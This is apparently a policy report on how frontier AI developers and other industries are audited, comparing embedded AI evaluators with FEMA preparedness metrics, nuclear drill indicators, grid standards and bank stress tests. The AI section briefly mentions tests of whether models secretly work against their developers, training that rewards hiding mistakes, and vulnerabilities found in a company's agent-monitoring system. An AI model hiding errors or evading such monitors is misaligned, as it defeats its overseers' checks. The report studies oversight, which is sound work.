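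A yearly audit is frequent enough for committees and written procedures, which change slowly, but not for model capabilities. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding a review after each major release or incident, and automated monitoring of anything that changes from day to day. An audit certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the company made a material change, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

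### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Supporters hoped these "embedded evaluators" would see problems that never appear in a finished product, such as a training method that rewards a model for hiding its mistakes.

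Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest.

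OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
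| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

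Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because it doesn't give them employee-level access. A potentially important restriction is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and there was no record of it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

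Employees also have to be willing to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell Apollo. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

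Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that this comparison reflects poorly on the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A bank also can't choose its inspectors or send them away. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host evaluators, so either company could presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it. METR could protest publicly, which would make an abrupt expulsion embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it.

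Small teams have still found useful things. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, discovered several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Since its staff moved in, METR has also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

### Who checks the auditor

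The companies that signed the White House Accord committed to hiring external auditors by the end of 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality, and an audit firm might even audit controls it had helped design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

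Both writers have a commercial interest, but they are right about the gap. Desai runs Schellman, which sells the kind of accredited assurance she recommends, and strict entry rules could favour established firms over newcomers such as METR.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator shows why such rules matter. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the company named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the audit fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

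#### Accreditation

An accrediting body would decide who may call themselves an auditor and could withdraw that status after bad work. *Frontier AI Auditing* bases this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to oversee the auditors of public companies after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The risk of losing accreditation gives auditors a reason not to approve a model carelessly. But a company could still look for the most lenient accredited auditor.

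The accreditor needs to be independent too. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If politicians controlled the accreditor, they could exclude evaluators for their views, and if the industry controlled it, companies could exclude the strictest evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a board with many members from outside the AI and audit industries, with several governments helping to appoint them.

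#### Payment through a third party

An auditor that depends on one client's fees will be reluctant to risk losing that client. Other professions commonly treat a client as a possible threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the Accord, and equally for each, would get about 17% of its fees from each company, which exceeds both limits. It would need other kinds of clients or a different way of being paid.

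Developers could instead contribute to a fund that pays the auditors. This would remove the conflict of interest only if the fund also chose which auditor assessed each developer. If developers kept that choice, auditors would still compete to please them.

Even an auditor that takes no money from developers may depend on them for access. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would fund themselves, but these non-profits would still need Anthropic to grant them access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be a setback but wouldn't threaten its existence. The same loss would threaten the existence of an evaluator that does all its work inside developers' offices. A legal right of access would make such an evaluator more independent than a new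 source of funding would.

#### Rotation

An auditor who stays with one company for years may become friendly with its staff, or reluctant to admit that an earlier opinion was wrong. Replacing the auditor every few years deals with both problems and gives a new team the chance to find what the old one missed. It works less well when only a handful of organisations can do the job, because the same few would take turns and each would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. If the company picks the replacement, it can use each rotation to get rid of a critical auditor.

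A related conflict arises when an auditor used to work for the company or hopes to work there later. Cooling-off periods, during which people can't move between auditor and company, are the usual remedy, but they would shrink an already small pool of experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company.

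#### Public reports

Publication makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but it was also a sticking point in the negotiations over embedded evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since a technical detail can be both commercially valuable and important for judging a risk. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly is a sensible compromise, because readers at least learn that something has been removed and whether METR objects to the removal.

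A published report doesn't help with questions the auditor had no chance to ask. METR has therefore proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose any redactions and the limits on evaluators' access. In the intrusion example, a report might then state that the auditor read 38 of the 85 logs and never saw the internal version of the model.

Publication can also make auditors timid. If a critical report hurts a developer's sales or share price, the developer might sue, and it usually has far more money than the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It warns against blanket immunity, which could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm that a careless audit missed.

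## FEMA's attempts to measure disaster readiness

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has examined disaster preparedness for more than 20 years, mostly without agreed criteria for success. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the federal response to disasters and gives states and cities grants to prepare for them. FEMA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, awarded over $52 billion in preparedness grants from 2002 to 2019, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020), but nobody could reliably measure how much readier the country had become.

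### The duty that Congress created

Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed local, state and federal responders on the Gulf Coast in August 2005. In October 2006, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which made FEMA responsible for developing a national preparedness system. According to *Measuring Disaster Preparedness*, Senate testimony by a GAO director (Jenkins, 2011), FEMA's guidelines on capabilities must be "specific, flexible, and measurable", and each component of the system must have "clear and quantifiable performance metrics, measures, and outcomes". FEMA must also compare current capabilities with target levels and work out the resources needed to reach them.

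Congress left FEMA to set the target levels. The Department of Homeland Security already had plans to measure preparedness, which GAO dates to 2004, but the 2005 hurricanes had interrupted them.

In September 2007 the department issued the National Preparedness Guidelines, which describe how to measure readiness. Officials first decide what capability the country needs, then assess what it has. The difference is the capability gap. They then choose ways to close the gap, allocate money, report the results and assess again. Every step after the first depends on the required level, because officials can't calculate a gap without one.

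FEMA tried several ways of carrying out these steps.

| Method | What it measured | Who supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| Target Capabilities List, 2007 | 37 abilities that governments need in a disaster | States and cities were to assess themselves against it |
| Comprehensive Assessment System, under development by 2009 | Nothing new; it combined existing data | Mostly states and grant recipients |
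| State ratings, 2012–2017 | Preparedness on a scale of 1 to 5 | States and territories |
| Quantitative state and local assessments, from 2018 | Amounts, such as people sheltered within 48 hours | States, territories, large cities and tribes |
| National assessment, begun in 2019 | Federal capabilities in a catastrophe | Federal agencies |

### A list of capabilities without levels

The department had drafted the Target Capabilities List by 2005. It planned to sort places into tiers by features such as population, density and critical infrastructure, so that a rural county would not have to match New York City. But the draft described general outcomes and did not specify how much any tier had to achieve.

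The list of "core capabilities" that replaced it in 2011 had the same weakness. Maurer (2013), in *National Preparedness*, gives the example of search and rescue, where the goal was to save "the greatest number of endangered lives in the shortest time possible". A team could claim to have met this goal whether it rescued 50 people in three days or 500 in one day.

By April 2009, FEMA was planning to write a quantified objective for each of the 37 capabilities. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) found that FEMA's project plan did not fully identify milestones for this work. It also found that 49 of the 72 plans for putting emergency policies into practice were incomplete, so officials could not fully test their roles in exercises. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations, and FEMA said it would hold workshops in all ten of its regions to define outcomes and resources for each capability.

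In November 2009, before the list had any numbers in it, FEMA published a guide that described it as a planning tool and not a set of standards or requirements. Eleven months later, officials were still developing measures, but only as guidance for state and local assessments.

### Combining data that did not match

FEMA responded to the Act's requirement for a national assessment with the Comprehensive Assessment System, a five-step process for analysing whatever preparedness data was available. GAO's *FEMA Has Made Limited Progress* (2010) examined six of FEMA's main evaluation efforts, for which the agency had budgeted about $58 million over three years.

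One of these efforts tracked what recipients did with their grants, another recorded how far states and localities had adopted a common emergency management system, and a third helped 12 states judge whether they could store and distribute supplies. Each was useful to the people who ran it, but their combined results did not measure the country's readiness. FEMA stalled at the fourth step, reporting national capabilities, and did not publish the first National Preparedness Report until March 2012.

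Two of the six attempts came closer to what the Act required. The Gap Analysis Program compared the resources a disaster would require with those that governments and companies had. FEMA discontinued it because states could not always supply accurate information. The Cost-to-Capabilities pilot tried to measure how much grants improved preparedness. Jenkins says the pilot ended because FEMA had difficulty establishing metrics. FEMA said it ended because stakeholders had raised concerns, and both explanations may be true.

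States and grant recipients reported much of the data themselves, and FEMA had no mechanism for verifying it. FEMA officials acknowledged that each state might interpret the questions differently, but said they believed the data was reliable overall. They introduced an online survey to make the answers more uniform. They said sending federal employees or contractors to collect and validate the data would be too expensive.

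That reply is hard to assess. The $58 million was a little over 1% of the roughly $5 billion that FEMA's two largest preparedness programmes allocated in the same three years, according to figures in *National Preparedness* (Currie, 2018). A full check of every state would have cost more. Its value would have depended on how much badly spent grant money it exposed, which FEMA could not know without doing the check.

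### Ratings from 1 to 5

A presidential directive in March 2011 again called for quantifiable measures. From 2012, FEMA required states to complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). Each state identifies the events that would test it most, such as a tornado or a terrorist attack, estimates their effects and decides what capabilities it would need. In a second document, now called the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR), the state compares those needs with the capabilities it has.

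Until 2017, states and territories scored the comparison from 1 to 5 (best). They rated planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises separately for each core capability, of which there are now 32. With 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, this produced about 280 ratings per capability. The table shows the share of ratings that were 1 or 2, FEMA's lowest category, for five of the weakest capabilities.

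| Capability | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster housing | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| Economic recovery | 55% | 47% | 43% |
| Cybersecurity | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| Natural and cultural resources | 52% | 47% | 38% |
| Supply chain integrity and security | 42% | 35% | 43% |

GAO said these capabilities showed little or no change. That fits disaster housing and supply chains, but the share of low ratings for natural and cultural resources fell by 14 percentage points. The ratings cannot show whether states had become better at protecting historic buildings or officials had become more generous in judging themselves.

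A state's rating could also fall when its readiness had not got worse. After the hurricanes of 2017 and 2018, some states lowered their ratings for disaster housing because they had found that the gap was larger than they thought. In Craven County, North Carolina, hundreds of people stayed in emergency shelters while travel trailers stood empty, because of problems coordinating the contractors who had to deliver and prepare them. North Carolina lowered its housing rating in 2018. In a national average, a state that had discovered more of its weakness would look the same as one that had become less prepared.

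### From a rating to a number of people

In May 2018, FEMA issued new guidance that replaced the ratings with amounts. Under the old method, a state might have given itself a 3 for shelter equipment and a 4 for training. In an example from the new guidance, a community sets a target of sheltering 20,000 residents, including 4,000 people with special needs, within 48 hours of a disaster and for 14 days. It then estimates how many it can shelter now.

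| Residents | Target | Current capability | Gap | Gap as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With special needs | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Others | 16,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| All | 20,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 | 15% |

This is much more useful than a rating of 3 or 4. The community can see that it needs 3,000 more places and that its shortage is proportionately twice as large for people with special needs. An outsider could check part of the claim by counting beds and supplies. But the current capability is the community's own estimate, and a count of beds wouldn't show whether staff could open the shelters within 48 hours.

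FEMA extended the new method to all types of capability in 2019 and began a similar exercise for the federal government. It worked with more than a dozen departments and agencies to develop nine catastrophic scenarios, including an influenza pandemic and an earthquake in the New Madrid zone. It also set 22 targets, including how quickly to restore power and water. FEMA acknowledged that its models left out knock-on events, such as aftershocks, but it allowed for the likelihood that federal responders would already be dealing with other disasters when a catastrophe struck.

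FEMA had planned to start collecting data on federal capabilities in 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the work, as the 2005 hurricanes had delayed the first attempt.

### What became of the 2011 recommendation

In March 2011, GAO recommended that FEMA finish its nationwide assessment by measuring federal, state and local capabilities against "tiered, capability-specific performance objectives". The objectives would define how much of each capability a given type of place should have, and FEMA could then direct grants to the largest gaps. An official task force on preparedness had also urged FEMA to adopt such objectives, according to an interview with Jenkins in Government Technology (2011).

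| Date | State of the work | Preparedness grants to date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | GAO makes the recommendation | Over $34 billion (2002–2010) |
| March 2013 | FEMA has national and state reports but no quantifiable requirements | About $39 billion (2002–2012) |
| April 2018 | FEMA is developing objectives and expects to finish in 2020 | Over $49 billion (2002–2017) |
| March 2020 | States use the new method, but FEMA has not implemented the recommendation | Over $52 billion (2002–2019) |

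GAO's findings in between were similar. In April 2016, GAO told Congress that FEMA still had difficulty establishing a framework to assess capabilities. It had also found that FEMA's headquarters and regional offices did not coordinate well in managing the grants and sometimes gave states inconsistent guidance. FEMA rejected GAO's description of these as longstanding problems and disagreed with its recommendation for a plan to fix them, but produced such a plan in October 2017.

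In its 2020 report, GAO acknowledged that the new method could meet the intent of the 2011 recommendation. It made four more recommendations, including that FEMA determine what it would take to close the gaps and tell Congress. FEMA replied that it could not estimate the cost until it had accounted for federal capabilities.

The status page for GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) lists all four of the newer recommendations as implemented. FEMA completed its first assessment of federal capabilities in 2022 and identified 24 national gaps. In December 2023 it drafted an investment strategy covering the resources needed for six of them, which the White House budget office approved in May 2024. FEMA had costed plans for only those six gaps when GAO closed the newer recommendation on gaps. FEMA told GAO that strategies for the other 18 would follow in 2025 and 2026. The page doesn't give the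 status of the 2011 recommendation, which was still open in GAO's 2020 report.

Since then, attention in Washington has moved to how much of the work FEMA should do. GAO notes that President Trump set up a FEMA Review Council in January 2025 to assess the agency's disaster response and recommend improvements. The council issued its final recommendations in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, both the recommendations and a House bill, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, suggest that states take on more responsibility for preparedness, response and recovery.

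Such a change would make it more important to know what each state can do. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025) found that state and local governments vary widely in their ability to respond to disasters. Federal and state officials told GAO that policymakers should communicate clearly with states about any change, give them time to prepare, and consider FEMA's role in coordinating federal help.

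### Why the numbers were so hard to produce

FEMA never settled what a prepared country would look like. GAO raised this problem in 2002 and again in 2009. A coastal state could aim to shelter everyone displaced by the worst hurricane in 20 years, or by the worst in 200. The choice determines how much taxpayers spend and how many people may go without help, so emergency managers cannot make it on technical grounds alone. Jenkins said in his 2011 interview that Craig Fugate, then FEMA's administrator, had suggested measures for tasks in the first 72 hours of a major disaster. Such goals would be easier to agree on and test, but would leave out most of recovery, one of the areas where states rated themselves weakest.

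States also had mixed incentives when they rated themselves, because a high rating suggested that past grants had worked and a low one supported a request for more money. Exaggeration is easier to detect when states report numbers, but only if someone checks them.

Letting states and cities set their own targets makes sense up to a point, because Florida and Alaska face different hazards, but it makes the gaps between target and capacity hard to compare. Suppose two counties with the same population and risks can each shelter 12,000 people. If one sets a target of 20,000 and the other 10,000, the first reports a gap of 8,000 and the second reports none. A grant programme that funded the largest gaps would give the first county money for setting an ambitious target, or an inflated one.

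Catastrophes are also too rare to test readiness regularly. North Carolina officials told GAO that it would not be prudent to buy and store temporary housing that the state might not need for several years. Disasters provide the best evidence available, but FEMA often failed to collect it. By January 2020, it had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters since the start of 2017. Staff were often busy responding to the next disaster. FEMA has since issued guidance on which reviews to prioritise and when to finish them.

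Exercises can partly replace real disasters as tests of readiness, but in 2009 GAO found that state participants and the White House's Homeland Security Council did not systematically track whether anyone had fixed the problems the exercises revealed. GAO also judged the data in three of FEMA's exercise databases too unreliable to use in its report.

Finally, disaster response involves federal departments, states, counties, cities, charities and private companies, and their capabilities overlap. During Hurricane Florence in 2018, New Hanover County in North Carolina relied on the state National Guard's high-clearance trucks to deliver food, water and fuel. If ten counties each counted the same 20 trucks, the state would appear to have 200. Each level of government can also make the opposite error and assume that another will act. The share of jurisdictions that considered the federal government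 responsible for housing disaster survivors rose from 46% to 53% between 2013 and 2017.

### What Congress could and could not enforce

Without the measures, Congress could still hold FEMA to procedures and deadlines, for example by asking whether it had issued guidance or published a report. The Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018 required FEMA to update congressional committees every six months until it completed the national assessment. Congress could also see where the money went. From 2013 to 2018, states and localities spent about 87% of the $8.3 billion in preparedness grants on areas where they already rated themselves highest and about 1% on recovery, including roughly $2.4 million for disaster housing.

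Congress could not use these figures to show that a state had failed, because no federal standard set how many people a state should be able to house. Congress also could not tell how much the other 87% had improved readiness. Some of it may have been well spent on maintaining existing capabilities, which several state and local officials said was their priority.

Other overseers had the same difficulty. In September 2010, the department's Office of Inspector General graded FEMA's work in ten areas of preparedness, from "substantial progress" to "limited or no progress". It did not assess each area in depth, and relied partly on its general knowledge of the field. The grades gave some indication of how FEMA's work was going, but did not measure how many people the agency could help in a catastrophe.

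Congress was partly responsible for the spending pattern. FEMA encouraged states to spend on their weakest capabilities but did not require it. FEMA officials told GAO that grants had to be linked to terrorism, which made it hard to use them for some longstanding gaps. The administration proposed a more flexible grant of $522 million for 2019 and $430 million for 2020, but Congress did not approve it. Stricter rules could have done harm, because some counties used grant money to pay their only emergency manager. Since 2020, the department has designated National Priority Areas to steer part of the money towards evolving threats, according to a GAO summary republished by OrangeSlices AI.

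Congress's strongest sanction was to cut the grant budget. In March 2011, GAO suggested that Congress consider limiting preparedness grants until FEMA completed the national assessment. The next month, Congress provided $875 million less for the grants than the president had requested. For 2012, it provided $1.7 billion, which was $1.28 billion (about 43%) less than requested. In its report on that year's budget, a House committee wrote that FEMA could not show how the grants had improved disaster preparedness.

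The missing measures probably contributed to the cuts but can't explain the whole decline in funding. The State Homeland Security Program had already shrunk from about $2.1 billion in 2003 to $528 million in 2006, before the Act required measurement. Combined funding for that programme and its counterpart for large cities fell from $1.67 billion in 2010 to $784 million in 2012. By 2017 it had risen to $982 million, although FEMA had still not completed the assessment.

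The cuts were also a blunt way to enforce FEMA's duty to produce the measures, because states and cities lost the money when FEMA failed. Without comparable data on results, Congress had no good way to spare those that had used their grants well.

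## Numerical standards in nuclear power, electricity, banking and public health

FEMA never settled how much capability a prepared state should have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's 95 power reactors, has a numerical standard for the people who would respond to a reactor accident. They have to get at least 90% of certain decisions right, mostly in drills, or the NRC sends inspectors to find out why. Electricity companies, banks and health departments also have numerical standards, with mixed results.

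### The nuclear safety goals

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) advisory committee and several industry bodies proposed numerical limits on reactor risk. The commission issued a trial policy in 1983 and a final one in 1986. Under the policy, as the NRC restates it, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people near a plant face from all other accidents. A second objective applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer.

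When the NRC adopted the goals, an average American had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective equals a risk of 5 in 10 million a year. That risk is too low to check by counting deaths, because among 10,000 neighbours of a plant that exactly met the goal, reactor accidents would cause one prompt death every 200 years on average. Engineers therefore estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators.

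A plant that misses the goals breaks no rule, because the NRC treats them as "goals" and not limits. The agency still uses calculated risk to set thresholds for things it can count, such as scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of the reactor. Under its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the NRC rates a plant green, white, yellow or red according to the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year.

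| Rating | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|
| White | More than 3 | The normal range across the industry |
| Yellow | More than 6 | An added risk of core damage of about 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Red | More than 25 | An added risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year |

The white threshold compares a plant with its peers. NRC staff generally chose values that about 95% of plants had stayed within, then used risk models to check that a plant at the threshold would not be much more dangerous. The check matters because a comparison with peers would be no protection if the whole industry were unsafe.

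### Drills at nuclear plants

The NRC set its emergency preparedness thresholds without a risk model, because no risk model calculates how many mistakes an emergency team can safely make. In an accident, staff have to classify the emergency, notify the authorities outside the plant, and recommend protective action such as evacuation. One indicator counts each required classification, notification or recommendation as an opportunity, and as a success if it is accurate and on time. Two other indicators cover who takes part and whether the equipment works.

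| Indicator | What the plant reports | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | Share of opportunities performed correctly over eight quarters | Below 90% | Below 70% |
| Drill participation | Share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event over eight quarters | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Facility and equipment readiness | Times in a quarter that a vital emergency function was lost for more than 168 hours with no substitute | 1 or more | 3 or more |

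The 90% figure has a weak basis. NRC staff looked at inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities, and counted every opportunity as a success unless an inspector had recorded a problem. That gave 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They then took the square root of the success rate as its standard deviation, which they put at 9.7 percentage points. Subtracting one standard deviation gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90%. Subtracting three gave 67%, which they rounded to 70%.

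The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. It isn't, but the 90% threshold still works reasonably well. The agency expected a typical single-reactor plant to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the eight quarters. If each had an independent 96% chance of success, the standard deviation of the plant's success rate would be about 1.8 percentage points. An average plant would then fall below 90% by chance only about once in 1,000 two-year periods, while a plant with a true success rate of 85% would fall below it more than nine times in ten. Experts from the NRC, the states and the industry agreed that 90% was a high standard that plants could meet.

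There was no usable data on drill participation. The NRC proposed a threshold of 80% and the industry accepted it, although some inspectors thought it too lenient to be meaningful. Companies had resisted the indicator because no regulation required anyone to take part in a drill and because it penalised plants with large emergency teams. The NRC insisted on it because, without a participation indicator, a plant could coach the same small team through several practice drills and report only the last result.

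A plant can still improve its score by holding more drills. If it has 14 failures in 120 opportunities, its success rate is 88.3%, but 30 more successes would raise it to 90.7%. Some NRC staff worried that this would make the number less meaningful. The agency decided that the extra drills were an advantage, since the purpose is to have practised staff.

The NRC also rejected several plausible indicators. It turned down the share of drill objectives met because each plant writes its own objectives and judges them differently, and the amount of training completed because people can finish a course and still perform badly. FEMA's self-assessments have similar weaknesses.

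#### What happened at Clinton

Clinton Power Station in Illinois had reported green for drill performance from late 1999. In February 2001 its owner, Exelon, found that staff had counted some drills towards participation but not towards performance. These drills were for the people who pass on emergency messages from the control room. According to the NRC (2001), about 11 of 44 of them had failed in late 1999 and 10 of 36 in August 2000. With these drills included, the success rate was between 86% and 89%, below the threshold for green, so the indicator should have been white.

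An NRC inspector examined whether Exelon had understood and fixed the causes. He found that it largely had, and better performance had already returned the indicator to green. But three people had failed in both years, so the plant hadn't corrected the problem the first time. The NRC made a preliminary white finding for that and gave Exelon 30 days to respond or ask for a conference that the public could watch. It didn't cite the company for the wrong data, because the error was not deliberate and the reporting system was new.

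The NRC sorts nuclear plants into five columns, from those that can deal with their own problems to those whose performance is unacceptable. A single white result moves a plant to the second column, which leads to an extra inspection, not a shutdown. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) still requires that inspection to cover root causes and whether the repairs will last. White findings that a company identifies itself now get a lighter follow-up, which gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. The emergency indicators have no red level because the agency had no risk calculation to justify closing a plant over them.

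#### How well the indicators have worked

When NRC staff tested the first set of indicators on plants they already had opinions about, the indicators separated the best plants from the worst but were less useful for those in between. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the average number of indicators worse than green fell by 86% between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. Serious precursors to accidents fell by about 60% over 25 years, and annual scrams are about half what they were in the programme's early years. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors were in the second column for 2025.

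In the last ten of those years, no emergency preparedness indicator went above green; every indicator that did involved a disturbance in plant operations. Plants may have become very good at drills. They may also have learned to stay above 90%, in which case the indicator can no longer be used to distinguish good plants from excellent ones. The fall in scrams doesn't resolve this, because it shows that fewer things go wrong, not that staff would cope if something did.

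The NRC has responded by inspecting less. It estimates that its revised programme will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that three emergency-preparedness inspections, including one on drill evaluation, will take place every two years instead of every year. King also recommended ending the separate inspection that verifies the indicators and moving its main checks into other procedures, because that inspection had found few errors that changed a plant's rating. This is a reasonable use of inspectors' time as long as companies keep reporting honestly, which they do partly because they expect to be checked.

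The companies already do much of the testing. Every two years, a plant holds a large exercise and writes the scenario for it. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) allots 10 to 12 hours for the agency to review the scenario beforehand, and NRC inspectors independently watch the exercise (NRC, 2026). Plants are also taking over security testing. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead observe attacks that the plants run.

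The newest indicator came from the industry and replaced a count of working sirens. That count had become pointless as plants switched to phone and broadcast alerts. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Frequently Asked Question 22-01* (2022) lists a contact at the industry's trade body for the proposal and cites professional judgement as the basis for the thresholds. The change needed the commission's approval and took effect in January 2025, almost three years after the proposal.

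### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

American utilities founded the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast. It wrote rules for keeping the grid stable, but companies could ignore them without penalty for almost four decades.

On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't notice when three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had not cut back. Other lines overloaded and tripped in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found that organisations had violated several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

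Congress provided for mandatory grid reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts each standard with industry experts. Utilities, generators, large customers and public bodies then vote in separate groups, so that the most numerous kind of company can't outvote everyone else, and the draft needs a weighted two-thirds majority. After NERC's board adopts it, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but can't write the text itself.

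Many of the standards contain numbers that an auditor can check against records. After the sudden loss of a large power station, the responsible operator generally has 15 minutes to rebalance supply and demand. If power flows exceed a limit that protects against cascading failures, operators have at most 30 minutes to reduce them. Another standard sets the minimum gap between a power line and a tree, based on the line's voltage and altitude.

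Six regional organisations audit the companies under NERC's supervision. The 2005 law allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and that limit has since risen with inflation. Florida Power & Light, for example, agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Companies also have to fix the fault and show that they have done so.

No cascading failure in North America has cut off as many people as the 2003 blackout. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because such failures were also rare before them. An outage in 2011 still left about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest and Mexico without power. However, auditors can now find overgrown trees before power lines sag into them.

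The system did much worse with cold weather, where protective measures were voluntary. In February 2011, cold weather disabled power stations in Texas and neighbouring states. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment, and NERC published non-binding guidance. Ten years later, a longer freeze disabled more than 1,000 generating units in the south-central United States. Texas operators had to cut power to millions of homes, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Mandatory cold-weather standards began to take effect in 2023.

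This is difficult partly because the industry votes on standards it must pay to meet. FERC can demand a standard, which limits this problem, but only if someone there sees the danger and presses for one. The law also leaves some matters out. Planners commonly aim to have enough power stations that shortages cause power cuts on no more than one day in ten years, but Congress didn't let NERC or FERC enforce such a target.

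### Bank stress tests

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators agreed that a bank's highest-quality capital should be at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk. The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks would stay above that minimum in a deep recession.

Each year the Federal Reserve sets out a hypothetical recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices. It collects detailed data on each bank's loans and investments and uses its own models to estimate the losses over about two years. If a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% in the test, its stress capital buffer is that three-point fall plus the dividends it plans to pay over a year. With dividends of half a point, the buffer is 3.5%. The buffer can't be less than 2.5%. The bank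 has to hold it on top of the 4.5% minimum, for a total of 8%, and the very largest banks have to hold more.

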